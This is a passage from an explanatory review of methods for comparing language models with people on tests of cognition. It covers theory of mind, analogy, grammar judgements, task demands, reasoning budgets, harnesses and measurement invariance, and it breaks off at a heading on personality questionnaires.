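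All these results are for models from 2023 or earlier, and Ullman expected later ones to pass his variations. He refused to supply a program for generating more of them, because developers could train a model on its output without teaching it to reason about beliefs. Hu and colleagues call this "training away". Test items can also end up in the training data when companies update their models. For a later model, passing Ullman's own stories is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning about beliefs than passing new stories written on the same principles.

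### The dispute over letter-string analogies

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with people on several kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings and "digit matrices", which are grids of numbers with one entry missing. GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired an ability to solve new analogy problems without any training on them.

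Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the letter-string puzzles might be easy for GPT-3 because its training text is full of the ordinary alphabet. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), their first study tested 136 people and three GPT models on puzzles with unfamiliar alphabets, and the people did significantly better than any of the models. A larger follow-up study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, included 263 people in its letter-string experiments.

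Each altered puzzle comes with its own alphabet, printed in full. In one of these alphabets, b and u are swapped, so b comes after t. If ijkl changes to ijkm, then qrst should change to qrsb, but a solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer qrsu. Other puzzles replace the letters with symbols, which have no familiar order.

Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit matrices and a set of problems in which the solver chooses the story most analogous to a given story.

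| Change to the problems | Effect on people | Effect on GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Simple letter strings with a reordered or symbol alphabet | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Missing entry of the digit matrix moved to a random place | None | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Digits in the matrix replaced by symbols | Little | Little |
| Possible answers to the story problems reordered | No strong effect | Strong effect |
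| Stories paraphrased | Apparently smaller | Apparently larger |

People and models both did badly on more complex letter strings, whatever the alphabet, so those puzzles are less useful for comparing the two. When Lewis and Mitchell repeated the original experiment with participants recruited online, these people did better on the simplest puzzles than the 57 undergraduates in the first study, while GPT-3 scored about the same as before. Some of GPT-3's original lead may therefore have depended on who took the test or how they took it.

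Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to Lewis and Mitchell's first study, and to another pair of critics, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, which came out before Lewis and Mitchell's larger study. Webb and his colleagues pointed out that they had invented the digit matrices for their own study, so GPT-3 couldn't have memorised those problems. They also argued that the shuffled alphabets test something besides analogy. To find the letter after t, or two places after it, a solver has to work out where t comes in a list, and language models were known to be bad at counting.

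To test this, they gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. Without being told to, it wrote code to find the positions of the letters and worked out the rest of the puzzle itself. It was then about as accurate as a group of 196 people, but much less accurate than them without code. Its mistakes also looked fairly similar to people's, since 46% followed a less abstract but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's first study.

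The experiment doesn't fully isolate counting, because the researchers changed two things at once. Without code, they told GPT-4 to give only the answer. With code, the model was also free to write out its reasoning, and usually did so at length. Either change could have produced the improvement. A third condition, with written reasoning but no code, would have helped to separate them. The sample was also fairly small, at 120 problems, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between GPT-4 and people.

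Lewis and Mitchell asked the models to name the letter just before or just after a given one in each made-up alphabet, and the models usually could. A full puzzle requires several such steps as well as the analogy, so counting may still have contributed to the failures. But counting is a much less natural explanation of why models did worse when the gap in a digit matrix moved, or why the order of the answers affected them.

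Given code and room to work, GPT-4 solved letter-string puzzles in a shuffled alphabet about as often as people did. A model that had only memorised analogies shouldn't have been able to do that, so GPT-4 wasn't limited to letter strings that resembled its training text. But when GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered directly, they were less robust than people in all three kinds of problem. The original finding that GPT-3 matched or beat people therefore can't show that it had the same general ability as people.

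Neither side tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. GPT-4's improvement is a reason to expect such models to do better with unfamiliar alphabets. A fair test of that prediction would need newly shuffled alphabets, as well as problems with moved gaps and reordered answers, where counting doesn't explain the results.

### Extrapolation as a third explanation

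Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) propose in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* that models extrapolate from patterns in their training text, and that the prompt determines which patterns they draw on. Their proposal is an alternative to the assumption, often made in debates about results like these, that a model has either memorised the answers or reasoned its way to them.

Bonial and colleagues reject the idea that models only memorise, because models can use expressions that nobody had written before. Researchers made up the phrase "winking at pringles", meaning to indulge in frivolity, and models could interpret new uses of it after a single example. But models do worse when a familiar task takes an unfamiliar form, such as arithmetic in base 9, where 7 + 5 is written 13. Bonial and colleagues think this is because the training text contains less that would help with the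 unfamiliar form.

A drop in score can't establish this by itself. People who understand how base 9 works would also make more mistakes in it than in ordinary arithmetic, because they have had less practice. More usefully, Bonial and colleagues say they would regard their account as incomplete if a model kept up its performance on altered problems that its training text couldn't help with. It is hard to know whether an item meets that condition because, as Shapira and colleagues note, the training data of the GPT models isn't public. The account also covers only models that work with text alone, so GPT-4's success with code falls outside it.

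### What models say about their reasons

An altered item tests for a shortcut that a researcher has already thought of, but asking for an explanation along with the answer may reveal one that nobody suspected. Mitchell and her colleagues did this with ConceptARC, a simpler version of the original ARC, the coloured-grid puzzles that came before ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle concerns one basic concept, such as inside and outside. People and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, had to produce the right grid and state the rule linking the examples.

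When the models' grids were right, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. At these rates, if a model and a group of people both got 80 of 100 grids right, the model would state the intended rule for about 56 of those 80 and the people for about 72.

One puzzle was about the difference between horizontal and vertical, and nearly everyone described it that way. o3 stated a rule that misdescribed the examples but happened to produce the right grid. The models received each grid as rows of numbers that stood for colours, such as 8 for light blue, and Google's Gemini found a rule that fit the examples but relied on those numbers. People looking at the colours had no numbers to use. Gemini's unintended shortcut also produced the wrong grid on the test.

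A rule that fits all the examples isn't a logical mistake, even if the designer intended a different one, just as pqrd isn't a mistake in a letter-string puzzle. People also gave something other than the intended rule about a tenth of the time. Which rule a solver uses matters because it affects how the solver will do on other problems. A solver that notices which shapes are horizontal could use the same idea on a photograph or a floor plan, but one that relies on the numbers for colours could not. Mitchell reports that the models' unintended rules were mostly of this narrower kind, so their scores may overstate how well they handle abstract concepts elsewhere.

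All this assumes that the stated rules are related to how the models produced the grids. Mitchell's evidence is that a model's rule almost always described the grid it had produced, even when the grid was wrong. That is better evidence than a match with correct grids alone, because a model that had recited the most plausible rule would often have stated one that didn't fit its wrong grids. But a model could also have produced the grid in some other way and then found a rule to fit it.

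A further test would help tell these apart. Suppose the horizontal bars stay and the vertical ones disappear in every example, but the horizontal bars are also longer. A model's stated rule is to keep the long bars. The researcher gives it a grid with a short horizontal bar and a long vertical one. If the model keeps the vertical bar, its answer matches the stated rule and not the intended one, which is good evidence that it used the stated rule or something very close to it. If it keeps the horizontal bar, the explanation was probably made up to fit.

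The timing of a model's explanation may also matter. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study of models' inner workings which found that models use the steps they have already written to produce a final answer. An explanation that comes after the answer can't have contributed to it in this way. Webb and colleagues also offered GPT-4's accurate explanations as evidence that it understood the letter-string rules, but whether those explanations contributed to its answers may likewise depend on when it gave them.

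A model's stated rule can reveal ability as well as shortcuts. When the models were given ConceptARC puzzles as images, they solved few of them, but they sometimes stated the intended rule and then got the size of the grid wrong. Someone looking only at their scores would have missed that they had understood those puzzles.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading a text and choosing a word. In the simplest method, called decoding, they train a small program to guess a fact about a story from these numbers, such as whether a character's belief is true or false. If the program guesses correctly for new stories, the numbers contain information about that fact. Hu and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Jamali and others that found information about true and false beliefs inside language models, using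 materials originally designed for recording from single neurons in people.

Decoding information from a model's internal activity doesn't show that the model uses it. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a feature or mechanism in a large network even when it contributes little to the network's behavior. In simple false-belief stories, the character who is wrong is usually the one who left the room. A decoder that seems to detect beliefs may therefore detect only that somebody left, which is information any model that tracks the plot would contain.

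To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see what happens. Suppose they run a model on two stories that differ only in whether Sally sees Anne move the marble. They copy the activity that seems to represent Sally's belief from the run where she sees the move into the run where she doesn't. If the model uses that activity to answer, it should now answer that Sally will look in the box, even though she is still away in the text. Its answers about where the marble is and what Anne thinks should not change. If they do, the researchers have altered more than Sally's belief. They would also need to copy an equal amount of unrelated activity, to check that disturbing the model in other ways doesn't have the same effect.

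Forcing unusual numbers into a network may set off a process that it doesn't normally use, so researchers also need evidence that the process operates without the intervention. If the intervention has no effect, the model may also keep the same information elsewhere.

Studies of models' internals have been most informative about tasks simple enough for researchers to know what a general method would look like. Millière and Rathkopf describe a 2022 study by Neel Nanda and colleagues of networks that learn to add as on a clock face, where five hours after nine is two. During training, such a network can contain both a general method for adding and a store of memorised answers, which later disappears. Either would give the right answer on problems the network has already seen, so its score on those problems couldn't show which it was using.

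*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, the 2026 study of two small models that learned simple letter strings from two examples, claims that the examples strengthen a mechanism for analogy already present in the models. If so, the jump in their scores after two examples doesn't show that they acquired the ability from those examples. Webb and colleagues likewise think that structured operations inside language models may support analogy, but they leave open whether these operations have anything in common with what the brain does.

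### Whether the route has to be human

Millière and Rathkopf argue that finding out exactly how a model solves a problem, and that people solve it differently, wouldn't show that the model lacks the capacity. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the tendency to treat any real difference from the human method as a sign that the model's method isn't general, however well the model performs.

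Millière and Rathkopf's main example is addition. A model might learn a method that gives the right sum for any two numbers but works differently from the one people use. It might even be better at addition than people are. In the preprint, they contrast this model with a huge table of memorised sums, which, like the multiplication table described earlier, can't handle new cases. Both the model and the table add differently from people, so that difference can't be what disqualifies the table.

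Millière and Rathkopf find a real case in linguistics. Many linguists in Chomsky's tradition deny that language models have any true command of syntax, on the grounds that the models are statistical systems trained to predict words. Millière and Rathkopf reply that a growing body of research has found that the models represent hierarchical sentence structure internally, even if they compute it differently than linguistic theories suppose. If having syntax means having the mechanism that linguists attribute to people, models lack it by definition and no experiment could show otherwise.

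One objection is that people are the natural standard, because human thought is the only clear example of thought that uses language, and models learn from text that people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, which researchers can revise as they learn how models work. The result might be a list of capacities that fits models better than the terms psychologists use for people.

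The charge of chauvinism doesn't apply to everyone who doubts a model's success. Ullman, and Shapira and colleagues, doubted GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers because the models failed when given new stories, not merely because they reached their answers in an unfamiliar way. Those failures are evidence that the models' method, whatever it was, wasn't general.

Ullman goes further, arguing that even if a later model passed every variation, someone could reasonably deny that it had theory of mind and still trust the same tests with children, because people care about how behaviour is produced as well as the behaviour itself. He gives the example of a recording that says "have a nice day" whenever a sensor detects someone passing. We can ignore the recording, he writes, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same thing and meant it.

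The recording is a poor comparison for a model that passes every variation, because a recording plays the same words to everyone and a single question would expose it. Ullman's point is stronger when the claim is that a model has a *human-like* capacity. That claim is partly about how the model reaches its answers, so evidence that it reaches them differently from people counts against the claim even if the model never makes a mistake. A psychologist who wants to use a language model to learn how people reason about beliefs needs the model to work as people do, but this isn't necessary for someone who wants to know whether a model can predict where a customer will look for a lost parcel.

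Even researchers who don't require a model to reason as people do have a practical reason to prefer that it does. Psychologists know a good deal about where human reasoning succeeds and fails, and much of that knowledge would apply to a model that reasoned the same way. If a model uses a different method, its success on familiar problems is weaker evidence of which new problems it will get wrong, so researchers have to test it on a wider range of them.

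GPT-4's use of code shows that one of the two claims can be true without the other. GPT-4 could solve letter-string analogies with code, since it found the rules itself and they worked in an alphabet it had probably never seen. But it didn't find the letters as people do, because, as Webb and colleagues concede, people don't write a program to find the letter after t. GPT-4 scored about the same as people, but we can't tell from that whether the rest of its reasoning resembled theirs.

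## Experiments on whether a model fails for an unrelated reason

A model can fail a test for a reason unrelated to the capacity being tested, just as Clever Hans could give right answers without doing arithmetic. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a language model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the capacity. Researchers who study animals and babies have long had to avoid the same mistake, and some of the best experiments on models borrow their methods.

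### Species-fair comparisons

In animal research, a "species-fair" comparison gives each species a reasonable chance to show what it can do. *Thinking Animals*, a review of a book on animal cognition, warns that researchers who give several species the same task haven't necessarily given them the same test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between people and machines should be species-fair too.

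One of his examples is about babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. They may just have poor control of their hands. When babies watch a puppet show in which some objects rest on a surface and others float in mid-air, they stare longer at the floating ones, which suggests that they expected those objects to fall.

A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak English, but that might be because they have the wrong vocal tract for it. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His vocal tract couldn't explain that, so his failure was much better evidence about whether chimpanzees can learn language than their failure to speak English.

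Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, with examples from programs that classify pictures. One is to give the machine a human limitation. Tiny changes to a picture can make a program misclassify it when people see no difference, but human eyes blur fine detail. One team searched for changes that would still fool programs after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. To make these programs call a cat a dog, the changes had to add doglike features that people could see, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog.

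Researchers can also give people a machine's limitation. A program had to choose from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "grey bars", which may explain why it gave a pattern of grey bars the seemingly bizarre label "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, the people agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

A fair comparison sometimes requires different materials for each group. An experimenter might reward rats with water, children with stickers and adults with money, because the same reward wouldn't motivate all three. In one study, people could recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrank below a critical size, when their accuracy dropped sharply. The researchers had chosen the patches by testing people. On those patches, the accuracy of programs fell gradually, which seemed to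 show that they recognised objects in a fundamentally different way. When another team chose patches by testing the programs, the programs' accuracy dropped sharply too.

Firestone also describes a difference between people and networks that these remedies don't explain. In a 2018 study, nine image-classifying networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. People learned one such same-or-different problem from six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. The test didn't seem to favor people, since both groups chose between the same two answers and even ducklings and insects can do similar tasks. Firestone concludes that the difference is probably real, though only for networks of that design.

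### Nested sentences

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", "are" goes with "keys" and "holds" goes with "man", so one noun-verb pair is nested inside another. Many linguists regard the ability to handle nested sentences as a hallmark of human language. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four language models on such sentences. When the inner noun and verb were close together, the models were nearly perfect, and better than people had been in earlier work. With three more words between them, like "near the cabinets" in the example, the models fell below chance.

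A model that had lost track of the sentence would guess right about half the time. These models preferred the wrong verb more often than the right one, so something was misleading them. In the example, a model might prefer "hold" because two of the three nouns before it are plural.

Millière and Rathkopf describe how another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, examined the way people had been tested in this line of research. They had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. To make up for this, Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. Since there were no human scores for those deeper sentences, the results on them show what the models could do but not that they outperformed people.

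One possible objection is that the examples taught the models to handle nested sentences. A few sentences can hardly teach English grammar from scratch, but they could teach a trick, such as matching the first verb to the second noun. The people's training and feedback could have taught them the same trick, though, so this objection doesn't justify returning to the original comparison. Examples without nesting would help settle the question, because they would show a model what kind of text to expect without showing it how to solve a nested sentence.

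Lampinen matched the conditions by giving models more help. Researchers could also match them by testing untrained people. If these people did about as badly as models without examples, the original gap would have come mostly from the training. If they still did much better, people would have an advantage at handling such sentences without preparation, even though models can catch up with a little help.

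### Asking a model and measuring its preferences

When a researcher asks a model whether a sentence is grammatical, the model has to understand the question as well as the grammar. Hu and Frank tested whether this extra requirement hides what models know. One of their pairs of sentences is "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

In the more demanding version, the prompt contains both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and a question about which is more grammatically correct. The model succeeds if it gives the right number a higher probability than the wrong one. Hu and Frank repeated each question with the sentences in the opposite order and averaged the two results. A model that always gave "1" the higher probability would therefore score 50%, even if it had learned English grammar perfectly.

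In the less demanding version, the researchers give the model each sentence separately, without a question, and calculate the sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to its words. The first four words are the same in both sentences, so only the last word affects the comparison. Suppose that after "Rachelle had bought that", a model assigns "chair" a probability of 0.004 and "chairs" a probability of 0.0001. The grammatical sentence is then 40 times as probable as the other one, so the model passes.

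Hu and Frank tested 13 models with one billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The models generally did better when the researchers compared probabilities than when they asked the models directly. The difference tended to be smaller for larger models, as expected if small models struggle with the question more than with the grammar. The Pythia and OLMo families didn't fit this trend, because they did little better than chance when asked, whatever their size.

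The study made similar comparisons in three other areas:

| What the researchers tested | More demanding version | Less demanding version | Did the gap shrink reliably with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Answer a question about two sentences | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes, but only just |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about the next word | Measure the word's probability | Yes |
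| Number patterns | Write the answer | Compare the listed answers' probabilities | Yes |
| Trick arithmetic | Write the answer | Compare the right and tempting answers' probabilities | No |

The grammar result is the weakest of the three positive ones, since a trend that strong would occur by chance almost 5% of the time. In one of the trick questions, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The larger models strongly favored tempting answers like this one, so making the task less demanding didn't reveal a hidden ability.

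Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, on number patterns and word prediction. On both tasks, the model did well on the less demanding version earlier in training than on the more demanding one. A researcher who used only the more demanding version would have concluded that the abilities emerged later than they did. A psychologist would make the same mistake about babies by using a test they fail because they drop their toys.

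Using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic, whereas turning the sums into stories adds reading. Hu and Frank want to make tests less demanding by removing the second kind of difficulty and leaving the first. They admit that they have only an informal idea of what is demanding for a model. They assume that a task is less demanding if it resembles the model's training or limits the possible answers.

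### The dispute over grammaticality judgements

A longer argument developed over whether comparing probabilities is fair. In 2023, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada published an experiment in which 80 people and three OpenAI models judged whether English sentences were grammatical. The models were ChatGPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3. Leivada and colleagues write that people were more accurate, especially at spotting ungrammatical sentences. The models tended to call every sentence grammatical, and they often changed their answers when asked again, while people mostly didn't.

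In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) paired each of the experiment's 80 sentences with a version that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested. When they compared probabilities within each pair, the models were perfect or nearly perfect on every type of sentence except centre embedding, the kind of nesting in Chomsky's "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". People had done worse than guessing on those sentences, judging only 47.1% of them correctly.

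They also questioned the answer key, which marks "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical even though 43% of the people accepted it. Some other sentences marked ungrammatical use "themselves" for one person, which many English speakers find normal. Dentella and her colleagues had attributed people's errors to performance factors, but at least some of these people seem to have accurately reported how they speak.

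Their third point was that the people had pressed one of two keys, while the models could give any written answer, which the researchers then marked. Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the people, to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards yes disappeared in every model they tested except davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 still did little better than chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people.

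Leivada and colleagues replied that this was a double standard. People had judged single sentences, but the models only had to give the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability, and nobody can measure sentence probabilities in a person's brain. If probability really reflects grammar, they argued, some level of surprisal should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability, so it is higher for less likely sentences. The best single cut-off had an accuracy of only .60 for davinci2 and .58 for davinci3, about the same as when the two models were asked directly (.59 and .56). For the 13 models that Hu and Frank tested, the best cut-offs had accuracies between .55 and .61.

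A model that gets every pair right can still produce these low figures. Suppose a short sentence made of common words has a surprisal of 20 and its ungrammatical partner has 26, while a sentence with rarer words has 45 and its ungrammatical partner has 50. The grammatical sentence is less surprising in both pairs, but a cut-off of 23 wrongly rejects the grammatical sentence with rarer words, and a cut-off of 47 wrongly accepts the ungrammatical sentence with common words. With ten pairs spread out like this, comparing within pairs would give the right answer all ten times, while the best single cut-off would classify only 11 of the 20 sentences correctly, an accuracy of .55.

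So the cut-off analysis shows that surprisal depends on much more than grammar, not that the models are insensitive to grammar. Length isn't the only other influence, since Leivada and colleagues got slightly lower accuracies when they divided each sentence's surprisal by its number of words. Rare words and unlikely events would still raise the average per word.

They anticipated this kind of answer, and replied that people don't need a second sentence for comparison, so a model that needs one already differs from them. But when researchers compare the probabilities of two sentences, the model never sees the sentences together. The researchers need the second sentence to interpret their measurement. They would need one with people too if they measured reading times, because people also slow down for long sentences and rare words. A single cut-off for reading time would probably classify sentences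 badly, and nobody would conclude from this that the readers didn't know their language.

A better objection is that models may assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences only because such sentences are more common in their training text. "That chair" is far more common in English than "that chairs", so a program that only counted which words follow which would pass on Rachelle's sentence. Comparing probabilities means the model doesn't have to understand a question, but it can still let a model pass by relying on common word pairs. Nested sentences are a better test in this respect, because matching the verb to the nearest noun often gives the wrong form.

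The low scores of davinci2 and davinci3 when given the same instructions as people are also hard to dismiss. Leivada and colleagues checked the raw answers and found strange ones, such as "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which the other team had counted as a correct C. When they counted such answers as wrong, people again did better than both models. They accept that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people, but point out that the test was online by then, so the models might have seen it.

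### Identical procedures and comparable demands

The two teams disagreed partly about what it means to match conditions for people and models. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends that researchers match the two tests as closely as possible, down to the individual trials, while also allowing for the strengths and weaknesses of people and programs. These recommendations conflict in the grammar dispute, because the same question about the same sentence is trivial for an adult to understand but may be a serious obstacle for davinci3.

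Giving people and models an identical procedure is the right choice for a claim about what a model does when someone asks it a question. Leivada and colleagues were defending roughly that claim. They say the 2023 experiment tested only whether those models could judge grammar as well as people, and did not show a general inability to learn grammar. Davinci2 and davinci3 couldn't reliably judge single sentences when asked, which a company would have needed to know before using either model to correct students' essays.

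For a claim about what a model has learned, comparable demands matter more, so the pairs are better evidence. But they don't establish that the models' grammatical abilities are human-like. Hu and colleagues support that claim by showing that the less surprising a sentence was to the models compared with its partner, the more likely people were to accept it, with a correlation of about −0.7. Much of that correlation could come from the test's mix of good and bad sentences, since people and models both tend to favour the good ones. The evidence would be more convincing if the models also predicted which bad sentences people tolerate.

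A model can also outperform people without being like them. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish human-level performance, which means getting as many answers right as people do, from human-like performance, which includes making similar errors and being unsure about similar things. GPT-4 agreed with the answer key more often than people did, so it was better than people by that measure but less like them.

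Task demands are hard to match because nobody can measure them directly. It isn't obvious that a question a person answers without effort is as easy as a test in which a researcher reads a probability off a model. One solution is to give both a task that avoids the disputed step, such as choosing the better of two sentences. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, gave ChatGPT a task of this kind and two rating tasks, using 148 grammatical phenomena for which an earlier study had collected ordinary people's judgements. Leivada and her colleagues would object that choosing between sentences isn't the same as judging whether one sentence is grammatical, but people and models would at least be doing the same task.

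### The reasoning budget

A model's score can also depend on how much computation it is allowed to do before it answers. Almost all language models are Transformers, which do a fixed amount of computation for each word they produce. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical results showing that a Transformer can't solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer at once. If it writes out intermediate steps, it does more computation and can use what it has written so far, much as a pupil may do a sum on paper that she would fail in her head. Millière and Rathkopf therefore treat a tight limit on computation as separate from the demands of the task.

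Developers train reasoning models to use this extra work, and researchers can control how much of it the models do. In a 2025 study that Millière and Rathkopf describe, a model's scores on difficult mathematics and science questions rose when the researchers let it write more before answering. The model itself didn't change, so the wrong answers it gave when it could write less were poor evidence that it couldn't solve those problems.

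A model can also do the extra work without writing anything down. Another model from 2025 can repeat an internal calculation many times before it produces any output. In one test, it had to fill the gap in a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks in jars, where the writer "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions, the model ranked "jars" above the right answer, "glow sticks". After more repetitions, it ranked "glow sticks" higher. Putting its reasoning into words can't explain the improvement, because the model produced no words between repetitions.

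Still, success on a large budget doesn't always show that a model had the ability all along. A model that can recognise a right answer but has no method for finding one might succeed by making many guesses, just as anyone with enough time can open a four-digit lock by trying all 10,000 combinations. To help tell the difference, researchers could read the model's written steps or test it on problems with too many possible answers to search.

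Time also matters for people, such as the rock-paper-scissors players who had three seconds per choice. Researchers who report only one budget for the model and one time limit for people can make either side look better by choosing those limits. Reporting results at several of each would show whether people and models level off at the same score, or whether one only needs longer to reach it.

### One model, two scores

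The software around a model can also affect its score. Suppose a test has 100 unfamiliar computer games, and the player has to work out the rules of each one by trying things. People can solve all 100, but a language model solves 60 in one run and 95 in another on the same day.

The two runs use different harnesses. A harness is the program that controls how a language model is called. It writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls other programs, and records what has happened so far (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). A language model needs a harness to play a game because by itself it only produces text.

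In a long game, the record of moves and observations can outgrow the model's context, the text the model can take into account at a given moment. Suppose the first harness drops the oldest part of the record, while the second replaces that part with a summary.

The model appears to fall far short of people if we look only at the first score, but to have nearly caught up if we look only at the second. Since the model is the same, the 35-point difference can't reflect a difference in what it has learned. If the harnesses are otherwise identical, the model probably lost those points because of how the first harness handled the record.

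Whether that makes the lower score misleading depends on what the test is supposed to measure. If that is the ability to work out the rules of a strange game, keeping the record in order is an auxiliary demand, and the higher score is the better guide. But deciding what to remember is part of learning from experience, and people have to do it for themselves. If the test is meant to measure learning from experience, the higher score is partly due to the harness and the engineers who wrote it, so it describes the model and harness together.

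Researchers have good reason to use the same harness when comparing different companies' models, but that harness may not suit every model equally well, or give any of them working conditions like a person's.

### Whether every failure can be excused

These results make it more important to address the worry that defenders can now excuse any failure by blaming the question, the budget or the harness. Animal research has faced a similar worry. The psychologist Euan Macphail argued that vertebrate species don't differ in the kind of intelligence they have, and that when one species outperforms another, details of the test may be the reason. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* largely supports him, and reports that researchers can often trace such differences to the situation. But this may not hold for every difference, and a critic could fairly ask what result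 would have counted against Macphail.

According to Millière and Rathkopf, a demand is genuine only if it lowers performance, and auxiliary only if it is independent of the capacity being tested. Someone who wants to excuse a failure therefore has to name the demand, vary it while keeping the rest of the test the same, and show that the score changes. It is not enough to say that models are "different" or that the test "wasn't designed for them".

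Lampinen's explanation of the models' errors on nested sentences does well by this standard, because he named the missing preparation and supplied it, and the models then caught up with people. Hu and Frank's explanation does fairly well too. They named the difficulty of understanding the question, removed it, and found the effect in several kinds of task. Webb and colleagues' explanation that difficulty with counting lowered GPT-4's scores on shuffled alphabets is less secure, because their experiment changed two things at once. Nobody found a task demand that explained why the picture-classifying networks failed to classify two shapes as the same or different.

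A change that raises a model's score might do so by giving the answer away. Researchers can check this by giving the same help to a system that almost certainly lacks the capacity, such as a program that only counts which words follow which. If a few examples let that program handle nested sentences too, the examples made the task solvable without the capacity. If the program still fails while the language model succeeds, the model's success depends on something the program lacks.

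Each demand that researchers remove makes the remaining failures more informative. In the earlier example with invented pass rates, removing the auxiliary demands could lower the probability that a failing model has the capacity, from 0.36 to 0.10. Someone could still blame an undiscovered demand, but that explanation wouldn't carry much weight until she found the demand and tested it.

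## Statistical studies of whether a test measures the same thing in people and models

An experiment with altered items or extra help usually checks for one shortcut or one auxiliary demand at a time. Psychologists who adapt a test for another country or age group also use a statistical method that examines all the items together, without having to guess beforehand what might go wrong. Most researchers who have applied this method to language models studied personality and attitudes, not abilities. Their results are little direct evidence about whether a model can reason, but some of the problems they found can also affect tests of theory of mind.

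### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if people and models at the same level of the construct have the same chances of each score. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the paper that described population mismatch and construct mismatch, use a definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

F(x | ξ = y, g) = F(x | ξ = y) for all x, y and g

Here x is a score, ξ is the test-taker's level of the construct, y is a particular level, and g is the group, such as people or models. F is the probability of scoring x or lower. The definition means that once we know a test-taker's level, learning whether it is a person or a model doesn't change how likely each score is.

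Nobody can observe the level directly, so researchers need a model of how it affects the answers. The simplest is the one-factor model:

score on an item = intercept + loading × construct level + error

The intercept is the average score of test-takers whose construct level is zero. Researchers often set zero at the average level of one group. The loading is how much the score rises when the level rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects the score, such as a lapse of attention, and averages to zero.

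Suppose a false-belief item has a loading of 0.1 in both groups but an intercept of 0.5 in people and 0.8 in models. At level 1, people average 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6 and models average 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.9. The models score 0.3 higher without being any better at reasoning about beliefs. A shortcut could raise their intercept, and an auxiliary demand that is harder on models could lower it. If the loading were zero in models, their scores on the item would not depend on their level.

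Researchers use factor analysis to estimate loadings from the correlations between items. If one construct affects all the answers, people who do well on one item should tend to do well on the others. On a standardised scale, the correlation between two items equals the product of their loadings, so items with loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 should correlate at 0.30. Researchers may find that the items form several groups, each with its own underlying factor.

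This method can only reveal items that don't fit the pattern of the others, so it can't detect a shortcut that helps equally on every item. If every item on the test had a loading of 0.1 and an intercept 0.3 higher in models, the scores would look the same as if the models were three levels better at reasoning about beliefs.

Psychologists distinguish several degrees of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one above it.

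| Degree | What has to be the same in both groups |
|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor |
| Metric | The loadings as well |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well |
| Strict | The amount of error as well |

The false-belief item above meets the metric requirement but not the scalar one. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) says that researchers need at least scalar invariance, or its equivalent for rating scales, before interpreting a direct comparison of people's and models' scores.

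### Personality questionnaires

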